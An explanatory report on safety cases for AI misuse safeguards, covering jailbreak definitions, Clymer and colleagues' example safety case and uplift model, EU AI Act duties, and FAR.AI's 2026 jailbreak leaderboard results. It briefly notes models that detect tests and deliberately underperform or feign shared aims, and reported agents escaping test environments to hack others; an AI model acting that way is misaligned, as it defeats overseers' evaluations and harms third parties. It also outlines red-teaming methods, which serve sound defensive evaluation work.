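# What a pre-deployment safety case can establish about an AI system's refusal of malicious requests

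## Safety cases, refusals and jailbreaks

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, usually before someone decides whether to build, license or operate the system. By 2024, academics, governments and AI companies had begun to consider writing them for AI systems, including general-purpose assistants available to the public.

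People may misuse such an assistant, for example by asking it for help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Developers train their models to decline such requests and add other safeguards, which are measures that stop or deter misuse. Before release, a developer has to judge whether these safeguards will hold against users it has not encountered, based on the tests it had time to run. In a safety case, the developer sets out that judgement and the grounds for it so that someone else can check both.

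### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objective* is the condition the system must meet to count as safe enough. The *argument* is the hierarchy of claims that leads to the objective. The *evidence*, such as test results and expert judgements, supports those claims. The *scope* is the conditions under which the argument holds: who can use the system, through what channel, with which safeguards running and for how long.

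Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary assistant open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes reports from expert consultations, from evaluations of what the model can do, and from a red team, meaning people whom the developer pays or rewards to try to defeat the safeguards before real attackers do. The scope allows for a year's expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the gains use up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

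Two rules distinguish a safety case from a collection of test results. First, its objective must concern an outcome, such as the system being safe enough. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process, and "the design follows the standard" describes a product, so neither meets this requirement. Second, the developer bears the burden of proof, because a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A company that reports thousands of hours of red teaming has supplied evidence, but it must still explain what the evidence supports and for which deployment.

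Safety cases were first developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety assurance had traditionally meant following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles. Regulators use them as a condition of a licence for nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways. The United Kingdom has been especially active in adopting them, and its Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which covers measures AI developers can take against misuse, takes its definition of a safety case from the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which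 requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. This doubt is more serious for AI because nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities, as Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge.

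### How a deployed assistant comes to refuse

Several mechanisms may produce what a user sees as a refusal by the AI. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with the kind of safeguards they expect leading AI companies to use.

The user first opens an account and passes an identity check, which makes it harder to come back under another name after a ban. When the user sends a request, an input classifier checks it before the assistant receives it. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the request gets through, the assistant may still politely refuse because of refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to follow written principles that prohibit help with large-scale harm. If the assistant complies, an output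 classifier checks the request and answer together and can still block the answer before it reaches the user.

Both classifiers log what they block, and the developer uses the log for slower measures. An account that repeatedly sends suspicious requests first gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of weaknesses, and buys working attacks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur might pay. It uses what it learns to retrain the model and the classifiers every 24 hours.

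A *refusal* comes from the model, and a *block* comes from the system around it. A model that readily answers a dangerous question may sit behind a classifier that catches the answer, which makes the system safer than the model. If the developer lets users download the model and run it on their own computers, the developer's classifiers and account bans no longer apply. Test results for the full system are then weak evidence about the downloaded model. Results for the model alone, in turn, may understate how well the full system resists malicious requests. A safety case therefore has to state in its scope whether the developer tested the model alone or the full system, and which of them it will release.

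### Jailbreaks, and when one counts as universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing is a different kind of attack, though the attacker may get the same result.

Most jailbreaks are narrow, meaning a wording that works for one question fails for the next. A serious harmful project involves many questions, so testers are especially concerned about a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 40 questions. If each takes five hours of fresh trickery, the whole set takes 200 hours. If the attacker instead spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak, getting all 40 answers takes little more than those 50 hours, and the next person can copy the method with almost no effort.

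People who test AI systems disagree on how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak very strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a human to carry out and that turns any question into an input to which the model responds as it would without restrictions. FAR.AI, a research organisation that red-teams AI models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refers to a jailbreak that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, which defines the range by subject but doesn't specify a share of requests.

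These differences affect what a developer can claim. FAR.AI would call a method universal if it worked on 80 per cent of harmful chemistry requests. Clymer and colleagues would not, because it fails on one request in five. It would also fall short of their definition if its answers were noticeably worse than an unrestricted model's. The sentence "our testers found no universal jailbreak" is therefore more reassuring under FAR.AI's definition, which counts more methods as universal. How Anthropic's wording compares depends on how broadly one defines the class of requests and how much of that class a jailbreak must unlock. Under all three definitions, a developer can truthfully report that testers found no universal jailbreak even if those testers obtained several individual dangerous answers.

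### Four claims a developer might make

A developer who says that a system "refuses malicious requests" could mean at least four things. The table lists them from the strongest claim about refusal itself to the weakest.

| Claim | A plain example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always-refuses claim | The assistant refuses every request for help with making a biological weapon. | One such request that the assistant answers. |
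| Rate claim | The assistant refuses at least 99% of the requests in a set that experts wrote to cover biological weapons. | A fair sample from that set in which the assistant refuses clearly fewer. |
| Cost claim | A novice with less than $30,000 needs at least 200 hours to get useful help past the safeguards. | A novice with that budget who gets the help in clearly less time. |
| Risk claim | With the safeguards in place, misuse of the assistant adds less than one expected death a year. | Sound estimates of attackers' numbers, persistence and chances of success that put the expected harm above that level. |

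The claim that an assistant always refuses harmful requests is the easiest to understand and the hardest to support. People can phrase a harmful request in an unlimited number of ways, so no finite test covers them all. The claim also depends on which requests count as harmful, and people disagree about that. A developer could make the claim true by having the assistant refuse everything, but this would block every harmless request too. Wrongly blocked harmless requests are called *false positives*, and any claim about refusal is hard to interpret without some idea of how many the developer accepted.

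A claim about a refusal rate is testable because an occasional failure does not disprove it, but it holds only for the population of requests that the developer names. Attackers retry and reuse what works, so their requests are not a random sample of that population. A system with a high refusal rate can also take little effort to attack. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts against a system that refuses 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

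A cost claim is directly about the attacker. To support it, the developer records how long skilled red-teamers take to obtain the harmful answers and argues that the attackers of concern would take at least as long. The argument therefore depends on who those attackers are. The $30,000 in the table comes from Clymer and colleagues, who define a "novice" as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than that sum available. A claim about novices does not establish what a well-funded laboratory could do. A cost claim can also stop being true overnight if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that took months to find.

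For a risk claim, the developer needs all of this and must also estimate how many people would try, how much effort they would put in before giving up, and how much *uplift* the assistant gives them, meaning how much it adds to what they could achieve without it. The top-level claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is of this kind. It states that expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold, which a developer can defend while admitting that the assistant will sometimes answer a malicious request. But claims further down the table depend more on facts outside the system, and it is harder to show that the developer has made an error. Nobody can observe a yearly probability of one in ten million, so a critic has to challenge the estimates that produced it.

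### The inability argument

A developer can also argue that misuse risk is low without relying on refusal. In an *inability argument*, the developer contends that the model could not give dangerous help even if it complied with every request. Buhl and colleagues use this form in their sketch, where experts set red lines, which are capabilities that would make serious harm possible, and the developer presents test results to show that the model does not reach them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats inability as the core argument against the need for heightened safeguards, and uses a safeguards-based case once a model has the dangerous capability.

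If the argument that a model cannot give dangerous help is sound, a jailbreak gets the attacker nothing of value, and it does not matter whether the safeguards hold. Showing that a skilled person can get such help from the model with its safeguards off would refute the argument. Testers will underestimate what attackers can eventually get from the model if they fail to draw out its best performance, or if it detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

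The inability argument also stops working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues start from that point. They assume the developer's own evaluations have shown that the model would give meaningful help towards harm without safeguards, so the safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

### What European law requires before release

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models already have to write something close to a safety case. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs who led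 the drafting call the code a voluntary tool. A developer may comply with the Act by other means, and signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

A developer that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. As published in July 2025, the chapter requires three things under the heading "Reasons for proceeding":

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks from the model are acceptable, including the safety margins;
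- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the developer decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators or other external parties had a say.

The safety margin must allow for people circumventing the safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The drafters give jailbreaking as an example of such pressure but set no refusal rate or number of hours. The developer must defend a risk claim, and must also propose and justify the criteria for what counts as acceptable. Neither a 99 per cent refusal rate nor a known jailbreak would by itself be enough to determine whether the developer has met the requirement.

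The second item on the list is important because it can require a developer to update its report. If a developer's justification assumes that no low-effort universal jailbreak is in circulation, the developer should name the appearance of one as a condition that would end the justification. If one then appears, the developer has to update the report. Serious incidents and material changes to the model's abilities or tools can also require an update, as can new findings that cast doubt on the original tests. For its most capable models, a developer must send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but even the interim version must contain the justification and the conditions that would end it.

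The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported the requests by the 26th. According to Mondaq, the safety questions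 covered the security of models, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

In December 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Those proceedings would concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, which is a different failure from answering a malicious request. It is still unclear how strong a developer's justification about jailbreaks must be for the AI Office to accept it.

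## A published safety case for safeguards against misuse

Clymer and colleagues published their example safety case in May 2025. Some of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the others at MATS, MIT and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the problem they wanted to solve. Companies were already testing their safeguards, but they still had to decide what to measure and what result was good enough for a given level of risk.

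The example sets out each claim that a real developer would have to establish. It cannot show that any real system is safe, because its developer and test results are hypothetical.

### What the developer claims

The argument's top-level claim is that, given its safeguards, the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level". That level is a threshold, T, for the large-scale harm expected from the assistant, in units such as deaths or financial damage per year. Companies' safety policies often describe risk in words such as "high", so the developer first has to turn those words into a number. Clymer and colleagues do not propose a number. The developer aims to show that a dangerous model with safeguards poses no more risk than a less capable model without them.

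This is a claim about risk, and it can be true if getting the answers takes so much time that few attackers finish. It sets no limit on false positives.

The main claims beneath it are as follows, with the labels that Clymer and colleagues use:

- C1: The assistant can push risk above the threshold through one pathway only, which is helping novices with a particular kind of attempt.
- C2: With the safeguards in place and the developer following its policies, risk through that pathway stays below the threshold.
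  - C2.1: The developer corrects the deployment within one month of identifying a risk that is too high.
  - C2.2: The evaluations do not understate the risk, including the risk one month ahead.
  - C2.3: The resulting estimate is below the threshold.
- C3: The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

C1 narrows the problem to something that a red team can test. For example, the developer might examine how the assistant could help a novice write a computer virus, rather than "cyber offence" as a whole. For every other pathway, the developer is in effect making an inability argument, based on an expert assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. If the experts are wrong and the assistant can also help a trained team with a laboratory, the rest of the argument does not cover that team, however well the safeguards perform against novices.

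The evidence for C2.1 is a set of policies. The developer commits to releasing the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, to testing the safeguards after release, and to strengthening them or restricting access within a month if the estimate rises too far. Clymer and colleagues say that C2.3 follows from the definition of the threshold, but it would be more accurate to say that it follows from the first policy, since the developer could not release the assistant if the estimate were above the threshold.

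C3 also rests largely on the developer's own commitments. Clymer and colleagues add that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A thief who copied the model could run it without the safeguards, so a real developer would need a separate argument that the model is secure against theft.

### Measuring how long an attacker needs

Most of the work goes into supporting C2.2, which requires the developer to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

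To begin the evaluation, experts on the threat write requests for each stage of the harmful project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. They withhold the set from the staff who build the safeguards, because safeguards tuned to those exact requests would do better in the test than in use. When a request is too dangerous to show even to a red team, the developer can use a safer substitute, but it has to justify the choice, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds of request equally thoroughly.

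Members of the red team then try to get the requests fulfilled. They can send the assistant anything they like and take the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. They submit the useful parts of its answers for grading on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards). They can try again after a low score, and they move on to another request once the score is high enough.

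This produces a curve for each red-teamer, with the time spent trying to evade safeguards on one axis and the number of requests fulfilled on the other. The shape of the curve matters as well as its height. Someone who gets nothing for 80 hours and then 40 answers in the next ten has probably found a universal jailbreak, while someone who gets one answer every eight hours is probably starting afresh each time. If nobody gets any answers, the developer has to decide how much an unsuccessful search can establish, which is a statistical question.

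The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because red-teamers who were really banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main evaluation, it only tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity check. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so the testers cannot use them and experts have to estimate what difference they would make.

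The developer also has to adjust its daily retraining for the test. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, so the developer may block a universal jailbreak before the attacker gains much from it. A red-teamer with the same jailbreak could finish the whole request set in an afternoon. To make the two cases comparable, the developer retrains during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

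Finally, the developer combines the adjusted curves and extends them as a smooth trend beyond the range of hours tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is partly why they recommend continuous testing.

Evaluations of real systems are usually narrower. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, they mostly cover the safeguards on the model itself and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI also recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

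### Whether the test is hard enough

Clymer and colleagues want the evaluation to be conservative, meaning any errors should make the assistant look less safe than it is. They divide this goal into several sub-claims about the main evaluation.

The developer must show that its test requests represent what attackers would ask. The only evidence for this is expert assessment. If the experts overlook an easier route to the same harm, every curve will be based on the wrong requests.

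It must also show that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released system. In the example, the only difference is more frequent retraining in the test, which makes the test harder for the red team than real use would be for somebody who needed many answers in one day. The experts reply that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day, so the difference does not weaken the argument. The argument therefore depends heavily on the limit of three, which the developer would have to defend for the pathway in question.

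Another sub-claim is that red-teamers are, on average, more competent than individual novices, have comparable resources, and have good reasons to try hard. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. It drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. Members of the public can also take part but earn money only when they succeed. None of the red-teamers owns shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain from a release and might prefer not to find ways around the safeguards.

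These precautions make it reasonable to think that one red-teamer can do more than one novice, but they don't show that the whole red team can find everything the public will. After release, many more people look for jailbreaks, including some who mean no harm but enjoy publishing what they find. A novice can then use a method that no novice could have discovered. Clymer and colleagues recognise this, and it is the main reason the developer keeps testing after release and lets its red team use jailbreaks that others have published or sold.

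Finally, the model must behave in the test as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues consider three reasons it might not: it might misbehave only rarely, somebody might have tampered with its training data, or it might be pretending to share its developer's aims. They judge all three implausible for this threat, partly because models did not appear able to keep up such a pretence reliably enough to survive safety testing. That judgement applies to the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

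The order of work follows the AI Security Institute's earlier guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which has five steps. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, and then describe the safeguards they plan to use. Next, they gather evidence that the safeguards work and make a plan for regular reassessment. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

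The fifth step is the hardest, and the guidance sets no number for it. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to make the decision by calculation. The Institute also advises developers to have third parties gather or assess the evidence, and sees value in letting relevant outsiders criticise the final justification. Clymer and colleagues follow this recommendation only in part. In their example, outside contractors and bounty hunters gather evidence, but no claim depends on an outsider having checked the argument.

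### Turning time into harm

Suppose the red team needs most of a day for each answer. Whether that is enough depends on how long attackers would persist and what they would gain. Clymer and colleagues therefore put the red team's results into an *uplift model*, a small set of equations for the harm that the assistant adds:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) is the yearly harm to expect with the safeguarded assistant available, and R(none) is the yearly harm to expect without it. Each is the number of attempts a year (a), times the damage from a successful attempt (D), times the average chance of success:

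R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, so the integral averages the chance of success over all of them. The chance of success after time t is p_none(t) without the assistant, p_post(t) with the safeguarded assistant, and p_pre(t) with an assistant that has no safeguards. Using p_pre in the formula for R(none) would be a mistake, because the calculation would then compare the safeguarded assistant with an unrestricted one, and the uplift would be negative for any safeguards that slowed attackers down.

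Nobody can observe p_post before release, so the developer works it out from p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of answers the attacker has obtained, Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Getting r answers takes r/Q days with an unrestricted assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards. An attacker who gets r answers has the same information either way and, according to the equation, the same chance of success. Safeguards reduce risk in this model only by slowing attackers down, so that more of them give up before getting those answers.

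An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year and spend 75 days on each, on average. An attempt that lasts t days succeeds with probability t/6,000 with an unrestricted assistant and t/60,000 without any assistant. Attackers make five requests a day, and each request takes 0.8 of a day to get past the safeguards.

Each answer then takes one day, with 0.2 of a day for the ordinary work and 0.8 for evasion, so the attacker gets 75 answers in 75 days. With an unrestricted assistant those answers would have taken 15 days, so the chance of success is 15/6,000, or 0.25 per cent. Because the probabilities in this example rise in proportion to time, the average attempt is enough to calculate the yearly total.

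| Situation | Chance that a 75-day attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year | Uplift (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.125% | 0.025 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1.25% | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.25% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Safeguards defeated by a universal jailbreak | 1.25% | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The safeguards remove eight-ninths of the uplift, and a universal jailbreak that eliminated the effort of evading them would restore all of it. If each success killed 1,000 people, the assistant would add 25 expected deaths a year with working safeguards and 225 after the jailbreak. Whether 25 is acceptable depends on where the threshold is set, which the equations don't determine.

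An average evasion time can also be misleading. Suppose half of the attackers in the example have bought a universal jailbreak and lose no time, while the other half need 1.6 days for each request. The average is still 0.8 of a day, but the uplift is about 0.114 successes a year, more than four times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the attackers with the jailbreak. It therefore matters that E(r) in Clymer and colleagues' model is a range of possible times with probabilities attached, rather than a single average.

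Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but believe a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so the number of attempts is the same with or without it. But a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. If it doubled the attempts in the example to 40 a year, the uplift with safeguards would triple, from 0.025 to 0.075. A cautious developer would assume more attempts when calculating R(post).

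Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unrestricted assistant. An attacker could instead give up on the questions that the safeguards block most reliably and look for those answers elsewhere, which would make the evasion time shorter than the model predicts. The same assumption makes the uplift negative if the safeguards are strong enough. In the example, this happens when evasion takes more than 1.8 days per request. Attackers would presumably stop using an assistant that slowed them down, so zero is the lowest sensible value.

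### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The calculation so far describes a steady state, but somebody can publish a universal jailbreak at any time. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace.

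With the example's settings, the yearly rate of harm starts to climb after the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold three months later and then levels off. The delay exists because someone who begins an attempt on the day of the jailbreak still has weeks or months of work to do. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to repair the safeguards or, if it cannot, to restrict access to the assistant.

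Response time is therefore part of the argument for safety. Under the same settings, a developer with identical safeguards could not make the case if it needed four months to react. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and suggest that developers rehearse their response before release.

Two things could eliminate the margin between one month and three. In C2.1, the developer promises to act within a month of identifying the risk, but it may not learn of a jailbreak as soon as someone finds it. If a group used one privately for ten weeks before the developer noticed, a response one month later would come after the three-month mark. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. News of a working jailbreak could attract many people at once, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

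The margin disappears for harms that an attacker can cause quickly. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume in their model that nobody succeeds in less time. If a universal jailbreak made large-scale harm possible within days, a one-month response would come too late. They leave such threats as an open problem.

The developer also has hardly any argument when an attacker needs only a few answers, even if the same evasion time from the red team would support a good argument against a project that needs many. At 0.8 of a day per request, a project that needs 100 answers takes the attacker 80 extra days, which may be enough to make most novices give up. A project that needs two takes less than two extra days, and the attacker can use two narrow jailbreaks instead of a universal one.

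Threats with many possible routes are also hard to cover, because the request set has to represent every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, such as creating certain kinds of malicious software. If red-teamers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get help with the rest. This inference is uncertain, and they expect the developer to support the choice of tasks with data or expert judgement.

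### Where the argument rests on expert judgement

The red team supplies only one input to the uplift model, the evasion time E(r). Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage from a success, the attackers' persistence and their chances without an assistant. They also estimate the chances with an unrestricted assistant, with the help of capability tests. In the full argument, four sub-claims have no support except expert assessment:

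- the assistant can push risk above the threshold only through the chosen pathway (C1), which experts judge from the results of capability tests;
- the request set represents what attackers would ask;
- the uplift model's assumptions and estimates are conservative;
- the assumptions in the simulation of a sudden failure are conservative.

Two other inputs depend partly on expert judgment. Experts supply the limit of three useful answers a day, and they adjust the estimated burden of bans to account for illegal methods that testers cannot try.

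These judgements can matter more than the red team's results. In the invented example, if the experts expect 20 attempts a year and the true number is 200, the real uplift is ten times the estimate, and more hours of red teaming would not correct the error. The developer would make a smaller error by overlooking a universal jailbreak, which raises the uplift ninefold.

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. A developer can choose pessimistic values for every parameter, but the researchers warn that overly conservative evaluations may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

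Safety engineers have proposed several methods for assigning a degree of confidence to each judgement in a safety case and calculating how confident to be in the conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offer an example in which the answer looks plausible, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. For now, a reader has to look at who made each estimate and on what grounds.

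### The objection that developers collect favourable evidence

A developer that writes its own safety case usually wants to release the system. Critics of safety cases argue that this leads developers to look for evidence that the system is safe and neglect evidence that it isn't.

Their best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in September 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave examined its safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to passages reprinted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But he concluded, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*,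 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The confirmation bias behind the Nimrod safety case is common, though that case may have been unusually poor. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without such bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the use of safety cases, accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible objection. They reject some other common criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development.

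Ryan Greenblatt makes the same objection about AI in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He argues that companies should instead publish reports that collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would still let a developer include a safety case in such a report, where others could criticise it.

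Clymer and colleagues' example is partly protected against this. The developer pays people to defeat the safeguards, and their successes automatically raise the estimated risk. But nobody in the example earns a bonus for showing that the experts have underestimated the number of attackers or overlooked a pathway. A developer eager to release could revise those estimates until the estimated risk fell below the threshold, without changing the tree of claims.

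In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a related concern that safety cases for advanced AI in general mostly start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. In their view, AI safety cases too often amount to saying that the developer looked for problems in a finished system and found none.

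Clymer and colleagues' example addresses only half of this criticism. Testing continues after release, but the example begins with a model that already has the dangerous capability. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in which the developer also presents evidence about earlier choices, such as whether it removed information about biological and chemical weapons from the training data. Clymer and colleagues mention removing such information in an appendix, but they warn that it may not work well because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

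One way to answer the charge of bias is to require authors to search for contrary evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that they look for ways each step of the argument could be wrong and deal with them before going on to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) would have them record every serious doubt, and how they resolved it, for reviewers to see. In a case like Clymer and colleagues', the record might include a jailbreak that an amateur found after the professionals had missed it. That would be evidence against the claim that red-teamers outperform novices, and the developer would have to explain why the claim still held.

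Another reply is independent review. The British government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). One result was the Authority, which regulates military aviation independently. The government rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases".

No regulator of that kind reviewed the first detailed AI safety cases, but outside researchers have reviewed at least one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the case Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own, partly because doing so would take the stealth of a top human expert. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review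 for three months.

They found little evidence for a premise the argument relied on, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. They also found counter-examples that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 an error in newly installed software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

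The review also showed how much information an outsider needs from the developer. Barrett and colleagues could not tell which parts of the system the argument covered, what Google DeepMind meant by severe harm, or whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release the model. A reviewer of a safety case for safeguards would need the red-teamers' individual curves and the experts' estimates and reasoning. They would also need the set of harmful requests, which the developer may consider too dangerous to share.

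## What a test without failures shows: FAR.AI's 2026 search for jailbreaks

When a red team finds no way past a system's safeguards, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have tried too few attacks or the wrong ones. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a test of four leading AI systems, in which it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of them and none on the other two. It described its methods in enough detail for readers to work out how much they can conclude from its failure to find any on those two.

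### How FAR.AI built and graded its attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. Most came from published research, code repositories and online forums, but FAR.AI adapted them because developers tend to patch attacks that circulate word for word. Twenty-three of the techniques, which the paper calls core strategies, can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 add to an attack or follow it up.

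The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI tested a sample. Its software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work. Each set covers the 23 core strategies about evenly.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specialised information that has little legitimate use, without saying what it was for. Outside experts reviewed these, and agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests, where more of the information has ordinary uses. The other half were less technical and made the harmful purpose plain.

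Sending every request through every attack to all four systems would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on only eight requests per domain. If the attack succeeded on at least four, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

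A separate AI model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details FAR.AI had listed for that request. FAR.AI used the developers' own online services, so any filters the developers had placed around their models were running.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks on two systems and none on the others

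The percentages in the table follow from the published counts.

| System | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | No average; estimated at more than $14,200 |
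| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | No average; estimated at more than $14,200 |

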